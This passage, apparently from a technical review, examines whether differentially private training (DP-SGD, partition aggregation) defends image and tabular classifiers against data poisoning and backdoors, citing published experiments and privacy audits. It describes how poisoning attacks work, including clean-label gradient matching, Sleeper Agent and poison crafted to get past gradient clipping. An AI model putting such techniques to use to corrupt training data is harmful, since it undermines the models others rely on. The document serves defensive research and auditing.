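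Training more models barely raises that ceiling. Ten thousand unanimous models would certify about 65 changes, and certifying 100 would take about 16 million. Adding noise works better, since doubling σ roughly halves μ, but it also lowers clean accuracy, as Liu and colleagues found. Longer training lowers the ceiling roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of epochs, from 50 changes at eight epochs to about 36 at fifteen. The 2026 paper also tested 10, 12 and 15 epochs and found that the certificates weakened.

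Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi published in 2021, provides a certificate without differentially private training. It uses a fixed rule to divide the training set into N separate parts and trains an ordinary model on each part, and the models then vote. Adding or deleting an example affects only one part and therefore at most one vote. If the winner leads by more than 2R votes, R such changes cannot overturn the result. The 2026 test gives the same condition for a procedure that picks one of the N parts at random, since that procedure has the profile δ = R/N for every ε ≥ 0.

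With 100 parts, the number that the paper used for comparison on CIFAR-10, the certificate can cover at most 49 changes, almost the same ceiling as 1,000 DP-SGD models. The paper also tried 150 and 200 parts on MNIST, for which the ceilings are 74 and 99. Each model then has less to learn from:

| Method | Models | Images per model | Most changes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, CIFAR-10, 8 epochs | 1,000 | 50,000 | about 50 |
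| Partitions, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 500 | 49 |
| DP-SGD, MNIST, 8 epochs | 1,000 | 60,000 | about 54 |
| Partitions, MNIST | 100 | 600 | 49 |
| Partitions, MNIST | 200 | 300 | 99 |

These limits apply to unanimous votes, and the certified accuracy depends on how many test images come close to them. A private model learns from the whole data set with added noise, while a partition model learns without noise from a tiny share of it, and either the noise or the shortage of data can harm the vote more. Partitioning takes less compute, because all its models together go through the data once per epoch. Its certificates also have no statistical error if training is deterministic. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthened these certificates, and *Run-Off Election* (2023) improved them further.

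For DP-SGD, the certificate applies to the vote of all 1,000 networks rather than to any one model, so after training the defender has to keep every network and run each one on every input. The 2026 paper notes that certification can be done offline and in parallel, which helps when the test inputs are available in advance. Liu and colleagues expected the extra computation to be justified only for systems that are especially sensitive to attack. Someone who releases a single DP-SGD model gets only the limit on the attack's success rate over training runs.

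### Backdoors with a changed test image

A certificate against poisoning alone covers part of the backdoor problem. If it holds for an image that contains the trigger, models trained on clean data would have given the same majority answer, and a trigger usually has little effect on such models. But an attacker can also choose a trigger that would fool a clean model to some extent. A joint certificate covers both the poisoning and the trigger, guaranteeing that the majority answer is the one clean models would have given for the unaltered image.

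To obtain one, the defender also adds Gaussian noise to the test image before each model classifies it. This noise makes a small change to the image hard to detect, just as the noise in training does for a small change to the training data. The size of a trigger, ρ, is the Euclidean distance between the images with and without it, which is the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixels. The paper represents the trigger by two normal distributions whose means are ρ apart, and adds their privacy loss to the total from training.

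Under the Gaussian approximation, the squares of the two effects add. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the trigger also has a size of 0.2, the trigger amounts to one standard deviation, and the ceiling on MNIST falls only from about 54 training changes to 50. The models must also remain unanimous on noisy images, which is harder. But typical backdoor triggers are much larger. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, a white square of three by three pixels on a black background has a size of 3, or 15 standard deviations of that noise, and no certificate is possible. Noise strong enough to hide such a patch would also obscure much of the digit.

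The same method works with partitions. If the noise on the test image has the profile δ_b(ε), the combined profile is R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ_b(ε), so the defender can certify triggers without training any private models.

### Following the weights instead

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) uses neither noise nor voting. Its method, Abstract Gradient Training, keeps a lower and an upper limit for every weight in the network. Both limits start at the weight's known initial value. For each batch, the method calculates the smallest and largest updates an attacker could cause, given any weights within the current limits and any permitted poison in the batch, and widens the limits to match. At the end of training, every model the attacker could have produced lies within the limits, and a standard verification tool can check how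 badly any of them could behave.

This certifies the model that the defender actually trained, with its own starting weights and order of batches, but the limits can become much too wide. To keep the calculation fast, the method picks the n most harmful examples separately for each weight, although a real attacker has to use the same n for all of them. The resulting excess carries over into the next step. Sosnin and colleagues suggested avoiding such approximations with mixed-integer programming, which can solve optimisation problems exactly, and *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) uses it. The computation needed for exact solutions increases quickly as networks grow.

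Abstract Gradient Training works on ordinary training if the attacker can only alter examples slightly, but it requires the trainer to clip each example's gradient if the attacker can plant arbitrary ones. It does not require noise, so clipping is enough to prove a limit on what a poisoner can do, even if the training is not differentially private.

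## DP-SGD with almost no privacy still blunted several attacks

In 2020, Hong and colleagues tested DP-SGD directly against poisoning attacks, whereas a certificate calculates from the noise how much poisoning a model can tolerate. They used DP-SGD as an off-the-shelf way to control gradients, skipped the privacy accounting, and chose the clipping norm and noise based only on the models' resistance to attack and their accuracy. Some of the settings that worked added no noise, so they had no finite ε.

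### Longer gradients that point elsewhere

Poisoned data can change a model only through the gradients it produces, so Hong and colleagues looked for a property shared by the gradients of all poisoned data. They made two kinds of poison from Fashion-MNIST. For the first, they overlaid a picture of a coat on a picture of a dress at varying opacity and kept the label "dress". For the second, a simple backdoor, they put a white square in the corner of 1% of the training images and labelled them "coat". During training they compared the average gradient of the poisoned examples with that of the clean ones, recording the ratio of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions.

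The dress-and-coat images had longer gradients than clean images, and the cosine was below zero, so training on them partly undid what the network learned from the clean data. The stronger the overlay, the closer the cosine came to −1. The ratio was larger when the poison was added during re-training of a finished network, because the network had already learned the clean images and their gradients had shrunk. The images with white squares also had unusually long gradients at first, but over 20 epochs both the ratio and the cosine moved towards zero as the network learned the square. Once the network has learned a backdoor, the poison's gradients no longer stand out, so a defence that works on gradients has to act early.

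Hong and colleagues gave the name "gradient shaping" to any method that limits the length of gradients and reduces the differences in their direction. Unlike filtering, it does not require anyone to identify the poisoned examples. DP-SGD limits length by clipping and reduces differences in direction by adding noise. The claim that all poisoning produces these differences in gradients goes further than the measurements behind it. The researchers measured two kinds of poison they had made themselves, on one data set, and for most published attacks they inferred the differences from how the attack works.

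### Flipped labels, and an attack that clipping made worse

To test indiscriminate poisoning, Hong and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell dresses from coats, using 10,800 clean images and adding poisoned images equal to up to 40% of that number. At 40%, random label flipping caused a relative accuracy drop of 0.028 in the undefended model. Clipping at C = 4.0 reduced the drop to 0.011. Tighter clipping, at 1.0 or 0.1, did no better, and adding noise while clipping at 4.0 increased the drop.

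The improvement was small in absolute terms. Random flipping lowered the undefended model's accuracy by two to three points, even with 4,320 wrong labels in the data, and clipping prevented one or two points of that loss. The effect on the gradients was also modest. Poisoned gradients were on average 2.53 times as long as clean ones without clipping and 2.22 times as long with it.

DP-SGD failed against a stronger attack by Steinhardt and colleagues, which computes the most damaging poison. At 40% poison, the undefended model had a relative accuracy drop of 0.178, and a clipping norm of 2.0 increased the drop to 0.217. Looser clipping didn't help, and neither did noise. At a clipping norm of 4.0, the ratio of poisoned to clean gradient length rose from 2.50 to 3.65.

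Hong and colleagues attribute the failure to the poison's composition. Of the 4,320 poisoned examples, 3,970 were copies of a single coat image, and the other 350 were copies of two dress images. Clipping limits what each copy contributes, but the contributions of identical copies still add up. The model fitted these three images first and then adjusted its boundary slightly for the clean data. Its accuracy stayed above 90% on the poison and below 80% on the clean images. Under random flipping, its accuracy stayed below 30% on the poison and above 80% on the clean images.

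They call this attack unrealistic, and a check for duplicates would remove almost all of it. But an attacker could vary the copies slightly to get past such a check, and the researchers did not test whether the attack would still work.

An attack's success seems to depend heavily on whether the model learns the poison at all. *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning* (2022) measured this learning directly for an attack with a different aim, making a model leak which records it was trained on. Under DP-SGD, the network's accuracy on mislabelled poison stayed at chance level throughout training.

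### One poisoned example

For targeted poisoning, Hong and colleagues used the attack from *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018). It is a clean-label attack, the kind described earlier in which the altered example keeps its correct label. The attacker takes an ordinary example b from the class the target should end up in, and looks for the x that minimises

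‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where t is the target, f(x) stands for the features that the network computes from x, and β sets the balance between matching the target's features and staying close to b.

The tests used the data sets Purchase-100 (shopping records in 100 classes, with 10,000 records used for training), Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The models were a logistic regression, a multi-layer perceptron (a plain network with a hidden layer) and a small convolutional network. Each model trained for 100 epochs on clean data, then for another 50 with one poisoned example added.

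The rules favoured the attacker, who knew the model's weights and had up to 100 candidate poisons for each target. The attack counted as a success if any candidate made the model misclassify the target at any epoch of re-training, provided overall accuracy barely fell.

| Data and model | Defence | Attack success | Relative accuracy drop | Estimated ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100, logistic regression | none | 46.58% | – | none |
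| | C = 0.1 | 9.33% | under 0.1 | none |
| | C = 4.0, σ = 0.01 | 8.97% | under 0.1 | about 250,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST, perceptron | C = 1.0 | 1.33% | 0.04 | none |
| | C = 2.0, σ = 0.8 | 0% | under 0.1 | about 3 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | none | 50.00% | – | none |
| | C = 0.1 | 21.00% | 0.48 | none |
| | σ = 0.4 | 21.21% | 0.15 | about 40 to 60 |

Clipping provided most of the protection. On Purchase-100, clipping without noise cut the success rate by a factor of five. The run with noise was no better, since 9.33% and 8.97% each correspond to about seven successes among some 75 targets. On CIFAR-10, clipping at 0.1 more than halved the success rate but also reduced the network's accuracy by almost half. The run with σ = 0.4 gave the same protection with a much smaller loss of accuracy. Noise doesn't restore accuracy, so that run presumably used a looser clipping norm.

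### How little privacy there was

Hong and colleagues did not report ε, so the values in the table are rough estimates based on their settings. The estimates cover the 50 epochs of re-training, the only phase that included poison, and assume δ = 10⁻⁵ and noise of standard deviation σC.

On Purchase-100 with σ = 0.01, each record enters about 50 batches and can shift the sum of gradients by 100 standard deviations of the noise each time. Treated as a single Gaussian mechanism, the whole run has μ = 100 × √50, or about 707. At values this large, ε is close to μ²/2, which is 250,000. The guarantee then allows one changed record to multiply the probability of any outcome by up to e^250,000, a number with more than 100,000 digits. For the CIFAR-10 run the factor is e^40, which is still too large to be a meaningful limit.

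In the Fashion-MNIST run with σ = 0.8, by contrast, an ε of 3 does limit the effect of a single poisoned example. If a model misclassified the target in 1% of clean runs, plain differential privacy would cap the attack's success rate at about 20%, and the tighter Gaussian calculation would cap it at about 5%. The 0% in that row is therefore roughly what the theory predicts, but the theory can't account for the runs without noise.

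In a further experiment with no privacy guarantee, Hong and colleagues trained the Purchase-100 model on clean data with DP-SGD's clipping and noise, then re-trained it in the ordinary way with the poison present. Nothing limited the poisoned example's gradient during re-training, yet the attack succeeded against only 13 of 78 targets, or 16.67%. Ordinary training followed by private re-training gave almost the same result, 13 of 73. With private training in both phases, the success rate was 8.97%, as shown in the table.

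To explain this, they trained two small networks on a toy data set of 700 training points in two interlocking crescents. The private network had a more intricate decision boundary and was more confident near it, so moving a point across the boundary might take larger changes to the weights. This explanation is a guess based on one two-dimensional plot, and it may not hold for a model with thousands of weights.

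### Several poisoned examples

Clipping alone did not stop an attacker who could keep adding poison. In tests on Purchase-100, Hong and colleagues found that the attack succeeded against at least 94.67% of targets at every clipping norm. But tighter clipping raised the average number of poisoned records needed from 1.08 at C = 8.0 to 5.43 at C = 0.1, and lowered accuracy by only 0.011. In a separate run, poisoning the undefended model took 1.79 records, so tight clipping made the attacker use about three times as many records, or perhaps five.

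Their explanation is that several poisoned records in the same batch can together outweigh the clipping. Five such records spread over 100 batches would seldom land in the same one. But they don't need to, because the small changes they make to the weights in separate steps also add up.

Strong noise did stop the attack, but it left the models too inaccurate to be useful. With σ = 0.4, the success rate against logistic regression fell to 7.14% and a successful attack needed 27.5 poisoned records on average, but the model lost three quarters of its accuracy. With σ = 1.0, no attack on the perceptron succeeded, and the relative accuracy drop was 0.612. DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise throughout training, while gradients from clean records shrink as the model learns, so the noise overwhelms them late in training. Hong and colleagues suggested scaling the noise to the average gradient length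 in the previous epoch, which would give up the privacy guarantee, but they did not test it.

### Newer clean-label attacks

These results all date from 2020 and come from tests on small models, against an attack that works best when the victim retrains an existing network. Stronger clean-label attacks appeared soon afterwards, and researchers have tested several of them against DP-SGD.

The best known is gradient matching, from *Witches' Brew* (2020). It alters images almost imperceptibly so that their gradients point the same way as the gradient that would train the network to mislabel the target. A network trained from scratch on these images therefore learns to mislabel the target while learning its normal task. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time against an undefended ResNet-18. Gradient noise could reduce this to below 15%, but only with a loss of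 more than 20 points of accuracy.

Later tests covered gradient matching again and two other attacks, Bullseye Polytope and Sleeper Agent. Bullseye Polytope places several poisoned images around the target in the network's feature space, with the target at their centre. Sleeper Agent is a backdoor attack whose poisoned images do not show the trigger. The results below come from *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) and *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024). All three papers used CIFAR-10 and poisoned up to 1% of the training images.

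| Attack | Year of test | Success, undefended | Success, DP-SGD | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope | 2021 | 100% | 85% | 92.0% | 69.8% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 2024 | 100% | 7% | 93.5% | 93.9% |
| Gradient matching, 40 epochs | 2022 | 25% | 2% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Gradient matching, 200 epochs | 2022 | 45% | 2% | 95.0% | 80.7% |
| Gradient matching | 2024 | 65% | 4% | 92.3% | 76.0% |
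| Sleeper Agent | 2024 | 35% | 5% | 92.4% | 74.8% |

DP-SGD reduced the success rates of gradient matching and Sleeper Agent to almost nothing. A network that misclassifies a quarter of all images, with its errors spread over nine wrong classes, would put a target in the attacker's class about 3% of the time by chance. DP-SGD also lowered accuracy by 14 to 22 points, more than other defences did. The method proposed in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, which drops training images whose gradients resemble no others in their class, limited gradient matching to a 2.3% success rate over 200 epochs and kept accuracy at 92.5%.

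The privacy guarantee in the 2024 tests was again almost meaningless. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin used ε = 1, which sounds strict, but they set δ to 0.05, about 2,500 times the reciprocal of the number of training images. With those values, group privacy gives no bound on the effect of four or more poisoned images, and their attacker had 500.

The two results for Bullseye Polytope contradict each other. In the 2021 test, the attack succeeded every time at noise settings of 0.0001 and 0.001, and 85% of the time at 0.01, where accuracy fell to 69.8%. Three years later, DP-SGD cut the attack's success rate to 7% without reducing accuracy.

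One likely reason is that the earlier test did not clip each image's gradient separately. *Witches' Brew*, which shares a first author with the 2021 paper, reports clipping whole batches to save time. The 2021 paper does not mention doing the same, but its private runs took barely longer than ordinary training (8 minutes 12 seconds against 8 minutes 4 seconds). Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, who used Opacus, a library that clips each example separately, say that DP-SGD makes training about ten times slower. The 2022 test also took barely longer with DP-SGD, so its figures may describe batch clipping too. The training set-ups differed in other ways, and no one has run the comparison with only the clipping changed.

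In the 2021 paper, DP-SGD had mixed results against visible backdoor patches. It lowered the success rate of a noisy checkerboard patch from 70% to 50%, but the success rate of a Firefox logo patch rose from 80% to 94%.

Clean-label poison can also be indiscriminate. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) slightly altered every image in CIFAR-10, which cut a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.6% to about 7%. DP-SGD with C = 1.0 and a noise setting of 0.005 raised it only to 24.6%. Adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to fool it, raised it to 83%. When the attacker controls the whole data set, clipping has no gradients from clean images to protect.

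In nearly all these tests, the attacker prepared the poison for a network trained in the ordinary way. Only *Witches' Brew* also tested an attacker who added the same clipping and noise while crafting the poison. This simple change made the attack more effective against the noisy training.

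## An experiment in which privacy made poisoning worse

Hong and colleagues cut attack success rates by clipping gradients without adding noise, so privacy cannot explain those results. A year later, in a short workshop paper, Oprea and Jagielski made the more general argument that differential privacy is not itself a defence against poisoning. They argued that when private training resists attacks, it is probably because it contains a robust algorithm, such as clipped gradient descent. They ran one experiment on noise without clipping and another on clipping without noise.

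### Measuring harm against an ordinary model

Oprea and Jagielski score a defence by its vulnerability and its friendly fire. If L is the average loss on the attacker's target, vulnerability is

V = [L(defended, poisoned) − L(ordinary, clean)] / [L(ordinary, poisoned) − L(ordinary, clean)].

A score of 0 means the defence undid the attack, and a score of 1 means it made no difference. The score is negative if the defended model does better on the target than the ordinary model trained on clean data.

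Friendly fire, for a threshold T and two models trained on the same data, is

FF = Pr[L(defended) − L(ordinary) > T].

It is meant to identify defences that protect the target but harm performance on everything else. For instance, a defence that ignores training examples with a high loss may preserve the model's overall accuracy but make it fail on rare kinds of input.

The loss in both formulas is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. The loss is 0.02 when that probability is 98% and 0.69 at 50%, and it has no upper limit.

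### Noise without clipping

The first experiment used logistic regression with objective perturbation, which adds a random term to the function that training minimises. As ε grows, this term vanishes and leaves ordinary logistic regression, so the method isolates the effect of privacy. Oprea and Jagielski used Ma and colleagues' synthetic two-dimensional data and the MNIST images of 3s and 5s, and scaled every input to length 1. They attacked one target at a time, replacing five training examples with mislabelled copies of it, and averaged the results over 100 training runs. They attacked 100 targets according to the main text, but 20 according to the appendix.

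| Data | ε | Accuracy | Vulnerability, median | Vulnerability, middle half of targets | Friendly fire, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 2.0 | 97.5% | 1.16 | 1.06 to 1.27 | 0.03 |
| Synthetic | 1.0 | 95.7% | 2.00 | 1.74 to 2.34 | 0.11 |
| Synthetic | 0.5 | 92.0% | 4.32 | 3.81 to 5.30 | 0.31 |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 97.2% | 9.23 | 7.07 to 41.87 | 0.19 |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 94.9% | 16.52 | 9.14 to 57.76 | 0.28 |
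| MNIST | 0.5 | 91.4% | 27.28 | 10.41 to 88.02 | 0.37 |

Stronger privacy made every column worse on both data sets. The friendly-fire figures come from models trained on clean data, with T = 0.1, so they measure harm caused by private training without any attack. At ε = 0.5, the median MNIST point had a 37% chance of being harmed in this way.

The vulnerability score can grow very large when the attack barely harms the ordinary model, and five wrong labels among thousands of MNIST images probably did little harm. A score of 27 therefore doesn't mean that the attack became 27 times as successful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary model gives the target's true class a probability of 98%, and five mislabelled copies lower this to 97%, which raises the loss by only 0.01. A private model that gives the true class a probability of 74% then scores about 27, although it still classifies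 the target correctly.

The algorithm may also explain why the scores were so much higher on MNIST. Objective perturbation adds the term b·w/n to the objective, where w is the weights, n is the number of training examples and b is a random vector. For a model with d weights, b has an average length of at least 2d/ε. The synthetic model has two weights and the MNIST model has 784, one for each pixel, so b is far longer for the MNIST model.

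On MNIST, the poison pulls on the weights much less than the noise does. With inputs of length 1, the gradient of one example in logistic regression has length at most 1, so the five copies together pull the weights in the target's direction with a strength of at most 5/n. In the same direction, the noise on MNIST typically pulls with a strength of at least 28/n at ε = 2 and 112/n at ε = 0.5. On the synthetic data, the noise's pull is about 1.7/n and 7/n. The noise is as likely to help the target as to hurt it, but cross-entropy is convex, so harmful pulls raise the loss more than equally strong helpful ones lower it. On this rough calculation, the noise caused most of the measured vulnerability on MNIST, and the poison contributed little.

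Scaling the inputs bounds the length of each example's gradient, so the ordinary model already had a mild form of clipping. The experiment therefore tests the effect of adding noise to a model that no single example can change very much. It can't show how much private training would help a model without that protection.

### The same points suffer from both

Oprea and Jagielski then asked which points private training harms. For each of 100 targets, they measured how much a single poisoned example raised an ordinary model's error, and how often 250 privately trained models classified the target correctly. The correlation between the two measures was −0.96 on the synthetic data at ε = 0.5, and −0.83 on MNIST at ε = 1, with the damage from poisoning on a logarithmic scale for MNIST. The points that were easiest to poison were also those private models most often got wrong.

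This is probably because these points lie near the decision boundary, where a small shift puts them on the wrong side, whether a mislabelled copy or random noise caused it. Private training is least reliable on the inputs that most need protection. But the correlation is between an ordinary model's response to poison and a private model's errors, so it doesn't show that poison does more damage to a private model than to an ordinary one.

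### Clipping without noise

In the second experiment, Oprea and Jagielski ran DP-SGD on the MNIST digits with the noise multiplier set to zero. They again used five mislabelled copies, with 20 targets and 25 training runs for each setting. The unclipped model was 95.7% accurate.

| Clipping norm | Accuracy | Vulnerability, median | Vulnerability, middle half of targets | Targets with vulnerability below 1 |
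|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 95.3% | 0.94 | −0.57 to 3.50 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 0.24 | −0.50 to 2.08 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 93.0% | 1.95 | 0.01 to 5.00 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 88.0% | 5.67 | 1.09 to 21.06 | not given |

They concluded that clipping offers some protection and does much better than objective perturbation, which always scored above 1. The evidence for protection is weak, because with 20 targets the percentages in the last column represent 10, 12 and 9 targets, about what chance would produce if clipping made no difference. Only C = 0.2 had a median well below 1. At C = 0.05, clipping did worse than ordinary training on about three quarters or more of the targets. Hong and colleagues' clipping results on larger sets of targets support the claim better than this experiment.

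Friendly fire was much lower than under objective perturbation, even with the stricter threshold of T = 0.01. At C = 0.05, it was zero for at least three quarters of the points, but accuracy still fell by almost eight percentage points. The harm must have been concentrated in a minority of inputs, which may not show up in the quartiles.

The two sets of vulnerability scores are also hard to compare because vulnerability depends on how well the ordinary model does, and Oprea and Jagielski list an accuracy of 100% for the ordinary MNIST model in the first experiment and 95.7% in the second. More importantly, neither experiment tested DP-SGD with both clipping and noise, the method whose success they wanted to explain.

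Their argument has other support in statistics, where researchers often build private methods out of robust ones. One extreme salary can move an average by any amount, so hiding one person's salary in the average takes a great deal of noise. A trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values first, hardly moves when one salary changes, so it needs far less noise. Its robustness makes privacy easier to achieve. Clipping plays the same role in DP-SGD. On this view, a defender who doesn't need privacy could keep the clipping and leave out the noise.

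### Two baselines, two decisions

None of this contradicts the bound that Ma and colleagues proved. For five replaced examples, the bound allows the private model's expected loss on the target to grow by a factor of at most 22,000 at ε = 2, 148 at ε = 1 and 12 at ε = 0.5. The proven limit becomes tighter as ε falls, while the measured vulnerability becomes worse. Splitting the top of the vulnerability formula in two shows how both can happen:

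L(private, poisoned) − L(ordinary, clean) = [L(private, poisoned) − L(private, clean)] + [L(private, clean) − L(ordinary, clean)].

The theorem limits only the first bracket, which is the damage that poison does to a private model. The second bracket is the harm that private training does when nobody attacks. Oprea and Jagielski published only the total, so their results don't show whether the first bracket grew or shrank as privacy became stronger. "Privacy made poisoning worse" is accurate only in the sense that the target ended up worse off.

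A company that wants private training only for security needs to know the total, because it can choose an ordinary model instead. A hospital that must train privately by law has already accepted the second bracket. It needs to know how much further an attacker could push the model, and Oprea and Jagielski agree that the theorem is more useful in that case.

The company's position resembles one in *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025), which studies users who coordinate changes to their own data to influence a firm's model. The technique is close to poisoning, though the users may have good reasons for it. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and a set of résumés, DP-SGD weakened the users' influence, but the researchers concluded that a firm could not use it to prevent significant influence without making its own model uncompetitive. Certificates can also reduce a model's performance, as *Provable Robustness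 against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* acknowledges.

### How far the result reaches

The choice of baseline seems sound for anyone deciding whether to adopt a defence. The numbers apply much less widely, because they come from a linear model and an attack so weak that it left little harm to undo. The same measure can favour private training when the attack is strong. In the 2024 test by Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, DP-SGD stopped nearly all the gradient-matching attacks. Even counting every misclassified target as harm, whatever the cause, the private network's vulnerability is only about 0.3. However, its friendly fire is severe, with roughly 16 more ordinary images misclassified in every hundred.

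Oprea and Jagielski acknowledged earlier experiments that didn't fit their conclusion. Du and colleagues had found in 2019 that private training helped against backdoors in much larger models, and Sun and colleagues had found that it gave more protection than clipping alone in federated learning. Oprea and Jagielski suggested that private training may affect neural networks differently from linear models, or that DP-SGD's noise may usefully change the course of optimisation. They also left open whether clipping would protect against attacks stronger than mislabelled copies of the target, which take no account of the defence. Jagielski and colleagues had designed stronger attacks that account for clipping.

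Later authors have treated the paper as one side of an unsettled dispute. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) wrote in *SoK*, a survey of how defences against one risk affect other risks, that poisoning "can be more effective" against private models. They cited Oprea and Jagielski for the view that any gain in robustness comes from the choice of settings, such as the clipping norm and the noise multiplier, and called for more work on the cause. The experiments don't support the claim about the noise multiplier, which was zero in every clipping run.

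Razmi and colleagues called the existing evidence on DP-SGD inconclusive and ran their own tests on image backdoors. They found that noise reduced attack success but lowered accuracy somewhat, and that the clipping norm also mattered. DP-SGD resisted backdoors well, they wrote, "contrary to the claims of some previous studies". Oprea later co-wrote the 2025 NIST report, which advises developers to weigh robustness against accuracy separately for each application.

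## An attack designed to survive gradient clipping

Private training may have stopped these attacks because it is robust, or only because most of them were designed for ordinary training. In 2020, Jagielski and colleagues designed a poisoning attack for DP-SGD itself, to measure how private DP-SGD actually is.

### Measuring ε with poison

A privacy proof gives an upper limit on ε, and an attack can give a lower one. By group privacy, k poisoned examples can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^(kε), if δ is zero. Suppose some outcome occurs in a share p₁ of training runs on poisoned data and a share p₀ of runs on clean data. Then

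ε ≥ ln(p₁/p₀) / k.

This is the inequality that Ma and colleagues used to limit an attacker's success, solved for ε instead.

Jagielski and colleagues trained 500 models on clean data and 500 on poisoned data, and counted how many in each group responded to the poison more strongly than a threshold they had already chosen using another 1,000 models. To account for chance in these counts, they used the Clopper–Pearson interval, which gives the range of true probabilities that could plausibly have produced a count. They took the low end of the range for p₁ and the high end for p₀. The resulting lower limit on ε is wrong at most 1% of the time.

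Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker plants one example, and the test flags 300 of the 500 poisoned models and 150 of the 500 clean ones. The raw shares give an estimate of ln(0.6/0.3), or 0.69. Allowing for sampling error, the true shares could plausibly be as close as 54.2% and 35.6%, which puts the lower limit on ε at 0.42. This result would refute a stated ε of 0.3 but not a stated ε of 1. If the attacker had needed four copies of the example to get the same counts, the limit would be divided by four, leaving only 0.10.

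The number of runs also limits the measured ε to at most 4.54. Even if the test flags all 500 poisoned models and no clean ones, the confidence interval still allows a true share as low as 98.9% for poisoned models and as high as 1.1% for clean ones.

### Getting past the clipping

Jagielski and colleagues found almost no evidence of privacy loss with an ordinary backdoor attack. They trained models to tell T-shirts from trousers in Fashion-MNIST and used a white square in the corner as the trigger. They clipped gradients but added no noise, so no finite ε holds, yet with this attack they could prove only that ε was at least 0.11. On CIFAR-10, where they retrained the last layer of an existing network, they never got a lower bound on ε above zero.

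Ordinary backdoors depend on poisoned examples with large gradients, which clipping shortens. In the new attack, the attacker instead finds a direction in which the clean examples hardly vary. Clean gradients rarely move the model in that direction, so even a short gradient can have a detectable effect. The attacker plants copies of a single example that lies in this direction, has an ordinary length, and carries the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability. For one simple private learner, ridge regression with noise added to the finished weights, a version of this attack provably measures ε to within a constant factor.

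On Fashion-MNIST, the attack's lower limits were on average 3.84 times those of the ordinary backdoor. On Purchase-100 with a stated ε of 4, it gave 0.46, while membership inference, which guesses from a model's errors whether a record was in its training data, gave 0.04. In further tests on two-layer networks, the researchers varied the clipping norm, the noise and the spread of the random starting weights, using one to eight poisoned copies. The table lists the highest lower limit for each stated ε:

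| Stated ε | Fashion-MNIST, usual starting weights | Fashion-MNIST, any starting weights | Purchase-100, usual starting weights | Purchase-100, any starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 1.90 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.72 | 2.43 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| infinite (no noise) | 0.79 | 4.54 | 4.52 | 4.54 |

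In the direct comparison of attacks, which included CIFAR-10, the stated ε was usually less than 12.3 times the measured ε, and 6.6 times in the best case.

In the runs without noise, clipping alone did not stop the poison from affecting the model. On Fashion-MNIST, when every run started from the same weights, the test separated the poisoned and clean models perfectly at all three clipping norms. When the starting weights varied as usual, the measured ε was only 0.10 at C = 0.5 and 0.79 at C = 2, because differences between the starting weights hid the poison's effect. On Purchase-100, where longer training and a penalty on large weights made the starting weights matter less, clipping alone gave almost no protection at C = 2. These results weaken the case for crediting clipping with private training's robustness, which two of the three researchers did a year later.

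### How much of the gap came from the measurement

The formula itself understates ε when the noise is Gaussian. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the best possible attacker against a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 1. At a false-alarm rate of 23%, the formula estimates ε at only 0.3. A few hundred training runs seldom include the rare outcomes that would reveal the full ε.

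Their remedy is to measure μ, the same Gaussian shift that the certificates use. If α is the rate of false alarms and β the rate of misses, then

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β),

and the usual formula converts μ to ε. In one test, the old method needed 100 million observations to get close to the true ε, while the new one needed about a thousand.

By a rough Gaussian calculation, even a perfect attack would have scored only about 1.1 at a stated ε of 4 and about 2.0 at a stated ε of 8, given 500 runs and the old formula. The best 2020 scores on Fashion-MNIST, obtained with identical starting weights, were 0.89 and 1.90. These were already close to the maximum possible scores, so much of the apparent tenfold gap came from the method of measurement. With ordinary random starting weights, both scores were about 0.5, so a real gap remained.

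### What the attacker can see and choose

The proof for DP-SGD assumes an attacker who can choose the gradient of the planted example at every step, choose all the other data, and look at the model after each update. This attacker is much stronger than one who can only add a few examples to a data set. *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) tested which of these powers mattered by giving them to an attacker one at a time.

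Their weakest attacker added an ordinary record and looked only at the finished model's error on it. On CIFAR-10 with a stated ε of 4, this gave a measured ε of 0.31. Crafting a malicious record raised the measured ε. Seeing every intermediate model added little if the record stayed fixed, and gave a measured ε of 0.25 on Purchase with a stated ε of 2. Choosing a new record at each step raised this to 0.37, and choosing the gradient directly raised it further.

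The strongest attacker also built the data set. The labels matched the untrained network's predictions, so the unpoisoned examples had almost no gradient, and a learning rate of zero kept those gradients small by preventing the network from changing. Only noise was left to hide the planted gradient, so the measured ε was 3.6, compared with the stated value of 4.

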